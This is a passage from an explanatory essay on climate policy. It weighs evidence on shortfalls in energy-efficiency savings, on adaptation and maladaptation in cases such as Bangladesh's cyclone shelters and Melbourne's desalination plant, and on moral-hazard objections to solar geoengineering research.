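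Rebound reduces the climate benefit of efficiency measures, but it also benefits the household, because a family that turns up the heating presumably values the warmth. Fowlie and colleagues valued this benefit at less than $2 a year. Even a 10°F increase would have been worth less than $30 a year by their method. They measured only heating inside the home, so they couldn't determine whether households spent the money they saved on other things that take energy to produce.

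A larger study, *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2023), examined the same federal programme in Illinois, using billing records for more than 9,800 homes served between 2009 and 2016. The researchers used machine learning to predict how much energy each home would have used without the work, then subtracted its actual use. The average home achieved 51 percent of its projected savings. This was not a randomised experiment, so the result depends on the predictions being accurate, but the larger sample allowed the researchers to test several explanations for the shortfall.

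Errors in the engineering model accounted for up to 41 percent of the shortfall between projected and actual savings. Wall insulation was the main problem. Fewer than a third of the homes received it, but if it had performed no worse against its projection than other work, the average shortfall across all homes would have been about 26 to 34 percent smaller. Furnace replacement was the only major measure that did not widen the shortfall.

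Workmanship accounted for up to 43 percent of the shortfall. Christensen and colleagues got this figure by simulating what would happen if every contractor performed as well as those at the 95th percentile. When they used the 75th percentile, a more realistic goal for a training scheme, the shortfall fell by only 16 percent. Fowlie and colleagues found no link between contractors' experience and savings in Michigan, but they had only a rough measure of experience. The Illinois evidence is stronger on this point because the team could follow individual contractors from year to year.

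Rebound explained only about 6 percent of the Illinois shortfall. These three percentages should not be added, because each is an upper limit from a separate simulation and the causes can overlap.

The Michigan model overestimated how much gas the homes used before the work by more than 25 percent. This may help explain why its predicted savings were too high, since overstating how much energy a home wastes also overstates how much it can save. Auditors could compare the model's estimate with past gas bills, but the Illinois model did not use bills at all. Few people had much reason to demand more accurate estimates. Fowlie and colleagues cite a survey which found that regulators in 81 percent of US states with significant efficiency programmes used advance engineering estimates to measure savings. They also report that contracts carried no penalty for failing to deliver the promised savings.

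### Appliance replacement in Mexico

Between 2009 and 2012, the Mexican government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) compared electricity bills using records for every residential customer in the country. Households with a new refrigerator cut their electricity use by 8 percent, about a quarter of what earlier analyses had predicted. Those with a new air conditioner used more electricity than before. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 1.5 million households, Davis and colleagues estimated that monthly use fell by an average of 11 kilowatt-hours with a new refrigerator and rose by 6 with a new air conditioner.

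Rebound is a plausible cause of the increase in electricity use from air conditioners. A refrigerator runs all day whatever the price of electricity, but people decide when to switch on an air conditioner, and they are tempted to use it more if it is cheaper to run. The extra cooling on a hot night may be well worth the money to a family, even though the programme failed to achieve the reduction in electricity use that would have helped the climate. Davis and colleagues concluded that the programme as a whole was an expensive way to reduce the damage from energy use.

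Other programmes have fallen short too. *Energy Efficiency Delivers Lower than Expected Savings*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), lists similar evaluations of schools and new housing. A list with that title probably leaves out successes, so it can't show how often programmes fall short. In one Massachusetts programme, insulation and draught-proofing achieved 73 percent of the projected savings, according to a report that Christensen and colleagues cite.

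### Which measures earned the label

A measure can save less than projected and still pay for itself. If engineers expect it to save three times its cost and it delivers half of that, it still saves one and a half times its cost. In Michigan, the model projected savings worth $9,810 from work that cost $4,585, so the work would have broken even at 47 percent of the projected savings. Homes achieved only about 30 percent, so the work did not pay for itself.

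In Illinois, about 42 percent of homes saved more on energy than the work cost, and the best of them saved much more. Weatherizing those homes was worthwhile even without any climate benefit. But officials have to identify them beforehand, using a model that is often wrong. Past energy bills would help, since a home that uses little gas can't save much of it. Limiting spending on wall insulation would probably help too, because Christensen and colleagues found no sign that homes with more of it had higher net benefits. Furnace replacement has a better claim to be called no-regrets than wall insulation, although a measure can lose money even when its savings are projected accurately.

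The economic argument for standards on new lights and appliances is stronger. Someone already buying a refrigerator pays only the difference in price for an efficient model, while a scheme like Mexico's pays to replace appliances before they have worn out. Savings from lighting are also easier to predict than savings from insulation, because a light's electricity use depends mainly on the power of the bulb and the hours it is on. ACEEE argues that standards can be very cost-effective where buyers make poor investments, and notes that Allcott and Greenstone accept this. The Michigan, Illinois and Mexican studies did not test standards, so their poor results should not count against standards. But a standard can still fail the no-regrets test if it forces people to pay for efficiency they will hardly use, as when someone in a cool town has to buy a more expensive air conditioner.

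Evidence from Michigan and Mexico suggests that whole-house retrofits for poor families and the early replacement of refrigerators and air conditioners were no-regrets measures only in engineering models. Governments may still want to pay for retrofits to reduce poverty, but they should compare them with other ways of helping the same families, such as giving them the money.

The Michigan programme approved any measure whose projected savings at least equalled its cost, with no margin for overestimated savings. If actual savings are 51 percent of projected savings, as in Illinois, a measure needs projected savings of about twice its cost to break even. It needs more than three times its cost at Michigan's 30 percent, and four times at the 25 percent found for refrigerators in Mexico.

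## When does climate adaptation help, and when does it raise vulnerability?

Governments promote energy efficiency measures such as home insulation partly to limit climate change. Adaptation means adjusting to the changes that happen anyway, for example by raising a sea wall or warning people about a storm. The case for calling many adaptation measures no-regrets is stronger than it is for home insulation, because storms, floods and droughts already kill people and destroy property. But protecting one group can endanger another, and people who feel protected may move to places that will later flood.

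### Warnings and shelters

Bangladesh has one of the best adaptation records. In November 1970 a cyclone killed about 300,000 people on its coast. Storm surges, in which the wind drives the sea over low-lying land, are the main cause of cyclone casualties, according to *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods*. In 1972 the government and the national Red Crescent Society founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme to bring forecasts, first aid and rescue to coastal communities. A cyclone in 1991 still killed about 139,000 people, according to *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. But one in 2007 killed about 3,500 and one in 2020 killed about 20, according to *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*.

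The warning programme was 19 years old when the 1991 cyclone struck, but warnings alone did not prevent a disaster. People who hear a warning also need somewhere to go. After cyclones in 1960 and 1961, the government built 132 two-storey council offices with shelters on the upper floor, according to *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*. Shelters saved many lives in the 1991 storm and then became the main form of protection, according to *Cyclone vulnerability assessment of the central coast of Bangladesh*. Warnings have also improved, and officials now use loudspeakers, flags, mosque announcements and, since 2009, recorded phone messages.

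Warnings and shelters may not account for the whole fall in deaths, because the four storms differed in strength and came ashore in different places, and Bangladesh gained better roads and houses over the same fifty years. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* reports that the average number of deaths per cyclone fell worldwide between 1980 and 2009, so some of the improvement may have had causes that other countries shared. Even so, a fall from hundreds of thousands of deaths to a few thousand is hard to explain without the warnings and shelters. About 70 cyclones have killed some 1.5 million people in Bangladesh since 1797, so both measures would be worth having even if the climate never changed.

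In a heat-health warning system, officials alert hospitals and the public when forecasters expect dangerous heat, and care workers check on old people who live alone. France set up a national system in 2004, after a heatwave the previous August killed roughly 15,000 people. The warnings cost little to send, but they save lives only if someone acts on them. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the fans and air conditioners people buy after a hot summer.

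### What the benefit-cost ratios measure

Analysts usually calculate a benefit-cost ratio before a project is built. They estimate the losses the project will prevent, add any other benefits, discount benefits that arrive later, and divide the total by the cost.

*Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation*, a 2025 paper from the environmental research organisation World Resources Institute (WRI), gives the highest recent estimate of the benefits, at more than $10.50 over ten years for each dollar spent. WRI examined 320 investments in 12 countries, which cost $133 billion in total, and added up the benefits forecast in the projects' own appraisals. Development banks or climate funds had approved all 320, so the sample excludes proposals they rejected. WRI thinks the true figure is probably higher, because only 8 percent of the appraisals put a money value on every benefit.

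Rising, Godfrey and colleagues (2026) give a lower estimate in *The macroeconomic case for investing in climate adaptation*, with a median ratio of about 4 to 1 across 15 studies and a range of 3 to 6. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the Gates Foundation funded the 2026 report as part of an effort to document the returns on such investments, and WRI contributed to the same effort.

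Both ratios are high enough to allow for some overestimation of benefits. If adaptation projects delivered only a quarter of their projected benefits, as Mexico's new refrigerators did, WRI's ratio would fall to about 2.6 and Rising and colleagues' median to 1, which is break-even. But adaptation can be worth its cost and still leave most of the harm. Rising and colleagues estimate that it prevents about 14 percent of climate losses worldwide and only 3 percent in poorer countries, though both estimates have wide ranges.

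More than 65 percent of the benefits that WRI could value did not depend on climate shocks. If that share applies to the overall benefit-cost ratio, each dollar spent would return about $6.80 even if no disaster came, and the average project would easily pass the no-regrets test. But some of these benefits may have been available without the adaptation. For example, a flood project in Vietnam also included new roads, which the government could have built anyway.

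The Climate Change Committee, Britain's official adviser on climate policy, has estimated the costs of adaptation but not the ratio of benefits to costs. Its *Well-Adapted UK Adaptation investment analysis* (2026) puts the investment needed at about £11 billion a year, or roughly 2 percent of all UK investment, with a range of £7 billion to £22 billion. More than half would go on cooling buildings and managing floods. The committee raised its capital costs to allow for planners' usual optimism, but it could cost actions in only seven of 14 sectors. It describes many adaptation actions as "low-cost and low-regret", but mainly means small changes to existing plans. The expensive engineering works that make up most of the £11 billion need a separate justification. Carbon Brief reports that the committee maintains adapting is "cheaper than facing the damages".

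Appraisals can also miss harm outside the project. WRI lists higher land prices as a possible benefit of the Vietnamese flood works. Prices may rise because the land is safer, but also because developers are preparing to build on it.

### Maladaptation and the Wonthaggi plant

Maladaptation is action that is meant to reduce vulnerability to climate change but instead increases it, for the same people or for others. A project that has no effect on vulnerability wastes money but is not maladaptive. In *Maladaptation*, Barnett and O'Neill (2010) distinguish five types and illustrate them with two water projects for Melbourne, Australia. In 2007, after a decade of low rainfall, the state premier announced a desalination plant at Wonthaggi that could supply 150 billion litres a year and a pipeline that would bring another 75 billion from the north of the state. Together they would cost at least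 A$4.25 billion.

| Type of maladaptation | Evidence from Melbourne |
|---|---|
| Raises greenhouse gas emissions | Running the plant would emit over 900,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year |
| Burdens the most vulnerable people | Water bills would rise, and the plant would occupy 13 sites significant to the Bunurong Aboriginal community |
| Costs much more than the alternatives | Recycled wastewater could supply 42 percent more water than both projects at 60 percent of the cost |
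| Weakens the incentive to adapt | Households that had learned to save water might leave the problem to the government |
| Limits later choices | The state would commit money and institutions to works that are difficult to change |

The strongest evidence against the two projects is their cost. On the figures in the table, a litre of recycled water would cost about 42 percent as much as a litre from the projects. But the recycling estimate came from a 2003 government paper, published four years before the premier announced the plans, and early estimates for large works are often too low. Barnett and O'Neill also recommend rainwater tanks, but these are least useful in a drought, when a desalination plant would still work.

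Water prices were expected to rise 11 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Four such rises would make water about 52 percent more expensive, which matters most to households that already spend a large share of their income on it. The government could have protected these households with rebates, so the harm came partly from how it chose to pay for the plant. The plant's supporters promised enough new renewable power to match its demand, but Barnett and O'Neill replied that the same power could have cut existing emissions instead.

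The drought ended in 2010, before the builders had finished the plant. Melbourne took no water from it until 2017, although customers were paying for it throughout. The state has ordered water in several years since. The plant could still be good insurance despite those idle years. In 2009 Barnett and O'Neill cited a $34 million desalination plant in Santa Barbara, California, as a warning, because the city had not needed it since 1990. The city restarted it in 2017, during another drought.

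Whether the Wonthaggi plant was maladaptive depends on the definition. Barnett and O'Neill quote a 2001 IPCC definition, under which an adaptation is maladaptive only if it increases vulnerability instead of reducing it. The plant made Melbourne as a whole less vulnerable to drought, so it is a doubtful example by that definition. It is a better example of high opportunity cost, because the state could probably have bought much of the same protection for less.

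### Levees, embankments and seawalls

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off the surrounding land. It stops the frequent small floods, so the land looks safe and people build on it. When a flood overtops or breaks the levee, it reaches far more property than before, which can cancel the levee's benefit. Researchers call this the levee effect or the "safe development paradox", and it is a form of moral hazard.

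| Situation | Houses | Average gap between damaging floods | Damage per house in each flood | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | 20 years | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Levee, no new building | 100 | 200 years | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Levee, 400 new houses | 500 | 200 years | $200,000 | $500,000 |

When a flood gets past the levee, the damage per house is higher than in an average flood without it, because only the deepest floods get through. If nobody builds new houses, expected damage falls by 60 percent. It returns to its old level at 250 houses and is twice that at 500. New residents gain from living there, so some extra damage may be worth accepting if they know the risk and pay for it themselves. Often they don't know the risk, and taxpayers pay for much of the rebuilding.

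From the 1960s, engineers in coastal Bangladesh built embankments around low-lying land to keep out salt water and high tides. The tides had been raising this land by spreading silt over it. Once the embankments blocked them, the silt settled in the river channels instead, so the riverbeds rose while the enclosed land sank. Rainwater could no longer drain into the rivers, and in some places it covered the fields for months. If a cyclone breaks an embankment, the sea floods land that is lower than it would have been without the embankment. *Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries* (Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that a large project to strengthen coastal defences also produced the levee effect by encouraging people to stay in dangerous areas.

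A seawall that protects one beach can increase erosion at the next. Waves carry sand along a coast, and much of the sand on one beach comes from the erosion of another. A wall that stops erosion at a resort also cuts off this supply, and barriers built out into the water trap sand that was already moving. The next beach then loses sand that isn't replaced, which gives its owners a reason to build their own wall. Colombia has 1,484 hard structures on its coast, mostly protecting tourist sites, and they have caused substantial erosion, according to *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation* (Reckien, Magnan and colleagues, 2023).

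### How common is the harm?

Eriksen and colleagues reviewed how adaptation projects affect vulnerability, at the request of Norway's minister for international development. Their 2021 paper covers 34 empirical studies of foreign-funded, self-described adaptation projects in developing countries. They found that some projects reinforced existing vulnerability, some moved it elsewhere, and others created new risks.

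In Malawi, a study of 27 donors found that the areas in greatest need received proportionately less money, partly because donors preferred places that were easy to reach or where they already worked. In Vietnam, dams and forest protection may have reduced floods in the lowlands, but they took land and forest from people in the mountains. Ethiopia made herders settle permanently in the name of climate resilience, and settlement programmes there have left herders with less secure food supplies.

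Eriksen and colleagues attribute such results to four causes: planners did not understand why people were vulnerable, the people affected had too little say, agencies relabelled existing development projects as adaptation, and few people asked what would count as success or for whom. The review is good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often, because its 34 studies are not a representative sample. The researchers began with projects they already knew and followed references from one paper to the next.

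The 2022 adaptation volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment found that adaptation was increasing in every region and bringing many benefits, but that examples of maladaptation were also becoming more common. A diagram in the report places successful adaptation and maladaptation at opposite ends of a continuum. The report no longer sorts measures into good and bad, so it can count a measure as helping in some respects and harming in others.

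Reckien and colleagues took case studies from a database of 2,032 articles and grouped the adaptation measures into 24 options. They rated each option on six criteria, using a scale from 1 to 4 where 2 is neutral. Three criteria cover effects on ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions and the wider social system, and the other three cover effects on people with low incomes, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. The average across all options was 2.3, slightly better than neutral.

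| Option | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Changes in diet and less food waste | 3.2 |
| Nature restoration | 2.8 |
| Social safety nets | 2.8 |
| Water use and demand | 2.0 |
| Accommodating rising seas, e.g. by refurbishing houses | 1.7 |
| Insurance | 1.4 |
| Hard coastal protection | 1.0 |

Hard coastal protection has the lowest possible score, which seems to conflict with the paper's statement that no option lies at either end of the continuum. More seriously, none of the six criteria measures how much damage an option prevents for the population as a whole. A seawall that keeps a large city dry can therefore score badly, while a change in diet scores well mainly because it reduces emissions and helps ecosystems. The researchers also weighted all six criteria equally and left out missing values, which were common for emissions and equity. The scores are useful as a list of side effects to check,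 but a government should not use them to decide whether to build a seawall.

### Coping with today's weather

*The dynamics of vulnerability* (Dilling, Daly and colleagues, 2015) accepts that reducing vulnerability to present conditions, such as today's droughts, is helpful, but argues that it may not be enough for a changed climate and can sometimes make matters worse. Measures that suit short-term variation may reduce flexibility later or move the risk to other people. Society also changes in the meantime, and experience of ordinary bad weather does not necessarily prepare a community for conditions it has never seen.

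Suppose a city uses 100 units of water a year, 25 of them on lawns. In a drought, it can ban lawn watering and cut demand by a quarter. If residents replace their lawns with dry gardens, demand falls permanently to 75. But if the city then lets new housing use the 25 units saved, demand returns to 100, and the city can no longer cut it by banning lawn watering in the next drought. Water managers call this loss of easy cuts demand hardening. It reduces safety only if the city commits the saved water to new users. A city that keeps the water in reserve is better off than before.

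*The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation*, an earlier presentation by Dilling, Daly and colleagues (2013), drew on interviews with US water utilities. Of 19 cities, 15 encouraged conservation outside droughts and 15 reported that their measures had reduced water use, but 10 also named lost flexibility as a drawback. Dilling, Daly and colleagues suggested that well-resourced cities should compare trade-offs rather than look for no-regrets measures.

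This complicates the advice for Melbourne, where Barnett and O'Neill feared that the desalination plant would weaken the habit of saving water. A city that has already saved most of what it can will need another source in a severe drought. Dilling and colleagues have a weaker case against the Bangladeshi shelters, because these protect people from stronger storms as well as today's, as long as the refuge floors stay above the surge.

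### Would flexible design and local control help?

Supporters of adaptation can reply that most of these failures came from poor design. Reckien et al.'s *Gauging the success of climate change adaptation* (Carbon Brief, 2023) argues that options such as insurance can often become more successful if planners address the harm to poorer groups and ecosystems. Eriksen and colleagues recommend flexible, inclusive and locally appropriate methods, citing a study of 111 rural water associations in Colombia whose own projects worked better than those that outsiders funded and directed.

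Flexibility would probably have helped in Melbourne. The state could have started with recycling and a smaller plant, then expanded if the drought continued. But reservoirs had been below 30 percent since March 2008, and a city of several million people cannot wait until its water has nearly run out to start a project that takes years. A staged plan would have cost less because the rain returned, but it would have been riskier if the drought had continued. Flexibility also removes much of the worry about demand hardening, because a city can hold the water it saves in reserve, though its officials must then refuse developers who want that water.

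Local knowledge helped in Bangladesh, where residents of some waterlogged areas cut the embankments themselves in the 1990s. The tides cleared the channels and brought in silt that raised the land, and the government later adopted the method. Farmers have to give up their fields while the silt builds up, so someone has to compensate them and decide whose land floods first. Local control does not guarantee fair decisions. Eriksen and colleagues report that wealthier and better-connected residents took most of the benefits of projects in Nepal, India and Tanzania.

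Local control of levees and seawalls can increase vulnerability. A town council gains tax revenue from houses behind a new levee, while the national government may pay for most of the damage after a flood. A resort may build a seawall that protects its own beachfront but causes a village along the coast to lose its sand. Local decision-makers have little reason to prevent this harm because it falls mostly on others. A regional or national authority could limit building behind the levee, or make the resort pay to replace the village's sand.

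## Does preparing for climate harm weaken efforts to prevent it?

In the early 1990s some environmentalists feared that governments would do less to prevent climate change if they expected to cope with it, just as people who feel protected by a new levee take a bigger risk by building behind it. This fear made adaptation an awkward subject in climate politics for more than a decade. It is now a leading objection to research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. If the fear is justified, a preparation that looks like a no-regrets measure could leave people worse off.

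### Moral hazard in insurance and climate policy

Moral hazard began as a problem for insurers. Corner and Pidgeon's *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* (2014) gives the example of a shop owner who may be less careful about locking up at night if they have good theft insurance. The paper also cites studies that link health insurance to unhealthy habits, and others suggesting that rebel groups take bigger risks when they expect foreign countries to step in.

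The term "moral hazard" fits climate policy only loosely, because a country that protects itself and then emits more still suffers some of the damage. Merk and Wagner call it a misnomer and suggest "risk compensation" or "lack of self-control" instead. The comparison with insurance works better when rich countries emit and poorer countries or future generations bear the losses.

People who raise the objection may be making any of three claims. The first is that individuals who hear about a remedy will take less care, for example by flying more. The second is that governments will adopt weaker emissions policies because they expect to cope later. The third is that interested parties, such as coal producers, will use the prospect of a remedy to argue for delay, whether or not they believe it would work. A survey of the public can test the first claim but provides little evidence about the other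 two.

Doing less to prevent a harm is sometimes sensible. Suppose a country could spend $5 billion on emissions cuts to avoid $8 billion of flood damage, then learns that a $1 billion wall would prevent $5 billion of that damage. With the wall alone, it would lose $4 billion ($1 billion for the wall and $3 billion in remaining damage), which is less than the $5 billion it would spend on the cuts. But if the wall prevents only $1 billion of damage, the country would lose $8 billion. Dropping the cuts might also harm neighbours whom the wall doesn't protect. Moral hazard is therefore a problem when people overestimate the remedy, or when someone else bears the remaining harm.

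### The taboo on adaptation

Al Gore, then a US senator, gave the best-known version of the objection in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. He called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". Many campaigners agreed that talk of adaptation meant giving up on prevention.

In 2007 Roger Pielke Jr and three colleagues attacked this view in a *Nature* commentary, "Lifting the taboo on adaptation". They argued that emissions cuts would take decades to affect the climate, that people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, and that poor countries were asking for help. One of their examples was flooding in the Philippines. The sea there was rising by a few millimetres a year, but groundwater pumping was making the land sink by centimetres a year, which emissions cuts would not stop.

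Gore changed his mind too. In 2008 he told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation took effort away from prevention, but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help.

Rising and colleagues estimate that adaptation prevents about 14 percent of climate losses worldwide. If losses would otherwise be 100, adaptation reduces them to 86, so weaker emissions policy would have to increase losses by about 16 percent (14 ÷ 86) to cancel the benefit. In poorer countries, where adaptation prevents only about 3 percent of losses, an increase of about 3 percent would be enough. This rough calculation leaves out what adaptation costs and what governments save by cutting emissions less. But it suggests that poor countries have the most to lose if rich ones weaken their emissions policies, since poor countries gain little from their own adaptation and have little control over global emissions.

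Global emissions rose both before and after adaptation became an accepted part of climate policy, so the trend alone can't show whether accepting it weakened prevention. The harm from treating adaptation as taboo is clearer. A coastal village needs a cyclone shelter whatever happens to emissions, and a government that delays building one to maintain pressure for emissions cuts puts the villagers at risk for an uncertain political gain.

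### The objection to solar geoengineering

Most research on solar geoengineering concerns stratospheric aerosol injection, in which high-flying aircraft would release reflective particles or gases that form them. Volcanoes also release such gases. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the world by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half. A European Parliament briefing, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), puts the cost of one degree of cooling at tens of billions of dollars a year.

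Particles put into the stratosphere to cool the planet fall out within one to three years, so someone would have to keep replacing them, perhaps for a century. If they stopped, the warming that the particles had masked would return over a decade or two, which is called termination shock. Carbon dioxide would also keep acidifying the oceans. These limits make moral hazard more dangerous here than with most adaptation. If governments emit more because they can cool the planet, more warming will return when the cooling stops.

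Well before scientists had money for climate engineering experiments, they knew that such research might weaken efforts to cut emissions. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) treats this issue as central to any discussion of climate engineering, but concludes that the relationship between research and emissions policy is too complex to say that encouraging one would discourage the other.

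In January 2022 more than 60 senior climate scientists and governance scholars called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, according to *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* by Hulme, who was one of them. Their *Non-Use Agreement* asks governments to withhold public funding, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, reject deployment and oppose the technology in international institutions. *Solar Geoengineering* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) argued that the present international system could not govern the technology inclusively and justly. For example, a country that wanted more rain and a neighbour that wanted less might never agree on how much cooling to allow. The campaign's open letter also warned that lobbyists and some governments could use the mere possibility of geoengineering to delay emissions cuts.

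Supporters of research reply that governments may one day consider geoengineering in an emergency, and will make worse decisions if they know little about it. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a five-year research programme costing $100 million to $200 million. David Keith, a University of Chicago physicist who has worked on the subject for decades, went further in September 2026, saying that the harms of a small, balanced programme appeared small compared with the benefits (*Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). But he also thought the world needed a trusted assessment of existing science much more than new science, which gives less support to outdoor experiments.

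A ban on research would work best if every capable country and company obeyed it. If only some did, the more cautious researchers would stop and the others would continue. The two sides disagree partly about which of these outcomes is more likely, and experiments on moral hazard can't settle that.

### Experiments with individuals

For *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Ponitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) recruited German internet users and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each person received €10, could spend any of it on carbon offsets at €1 per 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and kept the rest.

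| Topics in the information given | Participants | Average offsets bought |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 243 | 4.00 |
| Climate change and aerosol injection | 211 | 4.59 |
| Climate change, with extra detail on its future effects | 204 | 4.22 |

The differences between these averages were small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for education, attitudes and other factors, Merk and colleagues estimated that learning about aerosol injection led people to buy 0.77 more offsets, or about 39 kilograms of carbon dioxide. This effect is small but goes against the moral-hazard prediction. Even people who thought aerosol injection would be effective did not buy significantly fewer offsets than the comparison group.

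The adjusted result deserves some caution because the analysis left out 604 of the 1,262 people who finished the experiment. Merk and colleagues excluded most of them for finishing in under 12 minutes, which they took as a sign of careless reading. That makes sense when testing how people use information, but the result may not apply to the many voters who only skim the news. The reason for the increase is also uncertain. Merk and colleagues think people bought offsets to make aerosol injection less likely, but people who had no objection to laboratory research on it also bought more.

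A much larger experiment found almost no effect in either direction. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner showed messages about geoengineering to roughly 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether they supported an American environmental group. Only messages with extreme messengers or framings made much difference compared with ordinary climate messages, so the effects of neutral information may be a poor guide to those of a political campaign. Erbach cites another experiment, with almost 2,300 participants, in which information about solar geoengineering changed neither people's behaviour nor the climate policies they said they supported.

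Some opponents of geoengineering might even benefit from discussing it. Wagner and Zizzamia's *Green moral hazards* (2022) traces similar objections through American environmental history and recommends invoking an "inverse moral hazard", in which an alarming remedy draws attention to the problem it is meant to address. The German result is consistent with this effect, but the Facebook result suggests it is too weak to rely on.

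### Experiments with groups

Unlike individuals who buy offsets, countries have to consider what others will do. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, therefore had 120 students play a game in groups of three, with new groups every round. In each of 15 rounds, a player had 100 units of money and could invest some in mitigation, which reduced losses for the whole group. Students' earnings, about $21 on average, depended on how they and their partners played.

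From the sixth round, about half of the students could also use geoengineering after seeing how much their group had invested. Geoengineering was free but could only partly replace mitigation. Players wanted different amounts of it, and the highest amount any player chose applied to everyone. Researchers call this the free-driver problem, because the player who wants the most cooling can impose it on the others.

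Before geoengineering became available, both sets of students had invested about 48 units. In the last ten rounds, those with geoengineering invested an average of 41.0 units, compared with 32.6 for those without it. Groups also used about 25 percent more geoengineering than was best for them, and in about four out of five cases the player who preferred the highest level was responsible. Cherry and colleagues suggest that the other players invested more in mitigation to reduce the need for geoengineering.

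That explanation is plausible, but novelty might also explain part of the gap. Players in such games usually invest less as the rounds go on, and often start investing more again when something changes. The students with geoengineering got a new stage in round six, while the others carried on as before. The effect of novelty would probably wear off over the decades in which governments set climate policy.

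Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, studied the people who decide whether to use geoengineering. In the game, groups tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering, while the others, the citizens, could contribute to mitigation. The citizens contributed even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers avoided using it because they expected citizens to stop contributing, even though using it would have made everyone better off.

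The harm in this game therefore came from the fear of moral hazard, not from moral hazard itself. That fear may also have done harm outside the laboratory. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 note from the UK Parliament's science office, reports that some of the experts it consulted thought worries about moral hazard had delayed rules for research. But geoengineering was beneficial by design in the game, so a policymaker who refused it was making a mistake. Nobody knows whether real geoengineering would leave everyone better off, and a government may have other good reasons to refuse it.

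### Governments and lobbies

Merk and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address whether policymakers or interest groups would reduce their efforts. The games don't address this either, because students playing policymakers don't need campaign donations or coal miners' votes, and none of them profits from selling oil. A real minister might postpone emissions cuts even knowing that voters still want them, because the costs come before the next election and a promised remedy provides an excuse.

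Duncan McLaren's 2016 paper on "mitigation deterrence" shifted attention from people's attitudes to whether prevention is reduced or delayed. The term covers cases where governments do this because another remedy may become available, even if nobody has become careless. For example, a finance ministry might use an economic model to set its carbon tax. If the modellers assume there will be a cheap way to cool the planet in 2050, the estimated damage from each tonne emitted today will fall, and the ministry will set a lower tax. A survey of officials' attitudes would not detect this, because they could all have followed the procedure properly.

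*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) examines this effect in an economic model. When geoengineering is certain to continue, it lowers the carbon tax, which helps fossil fuels and makes research into removing carbon dioxide from the air less profitable. This undermines the popular argument that geoengineering could buy time for a technological breakthrough, because geoengineering also weakens the incentive to make one. If the cooling might stop suddenly, however, each tonne of carbon dioxide in the air adds to the possible shock, so emitting another tonne can do more damage than it would without geoengineering. The model can show that geoengineering might discourage emissions cuts, but not that governments would behave as it assumes.

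Carbon removal is the closest real example. Lazard (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment essay collection *Planetary Power*, notes that many countries openly discuss removal as part of their net-zero targets, although they now remove little compared with what the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways require. Relying on future removal may have made it easier for governments to accept higher emissions now. But it may also have helped them agree to net-zero targets, and it is hard to know what they would have promised without it.

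At least one politician has clearly used geoengineering to argue against emissions cuts. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, urged readers to oppose a Senate bill that would cap emissions, and promoted geoengineering as a way to address warming for a few billion dollars a year. The bill failed, but many senators already objected to its cost, so his argument probably made little difference. Erbach reports no evidence that the prospect of solar geoengineering is driving the continued rise in emissions. Critics of AI companies make a charge similar to the one about geoengineering when they describe safety work as cover for racing.

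American politicians have since become more hostile to solar geoengineering. Four states have banned experiments with it, and 14 more were considering bans in May 2026. The opposition comes from both parties. A politician who wants to ban geoengineering can't easily present it as a reason to burn more coal. This could change if the technology becomes more popular or more companies invest in it.

### What happened to the research

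Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release a small amount of reflective particles from a balloon to study how they behaved. Its first flight, scheduled for northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested only the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected along with environmental groups, and Harvard called off the flight. The university ended the project in 2024 without releasing anything. Public opposition also stopped a planned experiment in California.

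In Britain, by contrast, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, announced £56.8 million in May 2025 for 21 projects on cooling the climate. They include five small outdoor experiments. POST describes small releases as typically between one kilogram and one tonne of material, far too little to affect the climate. ARIA appointed an independent committee to oversee the outdoor work but did not plan to hold a public consultation on the programme, according to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament. The British government says it opposes deploying cooling methods but supports responsible research.

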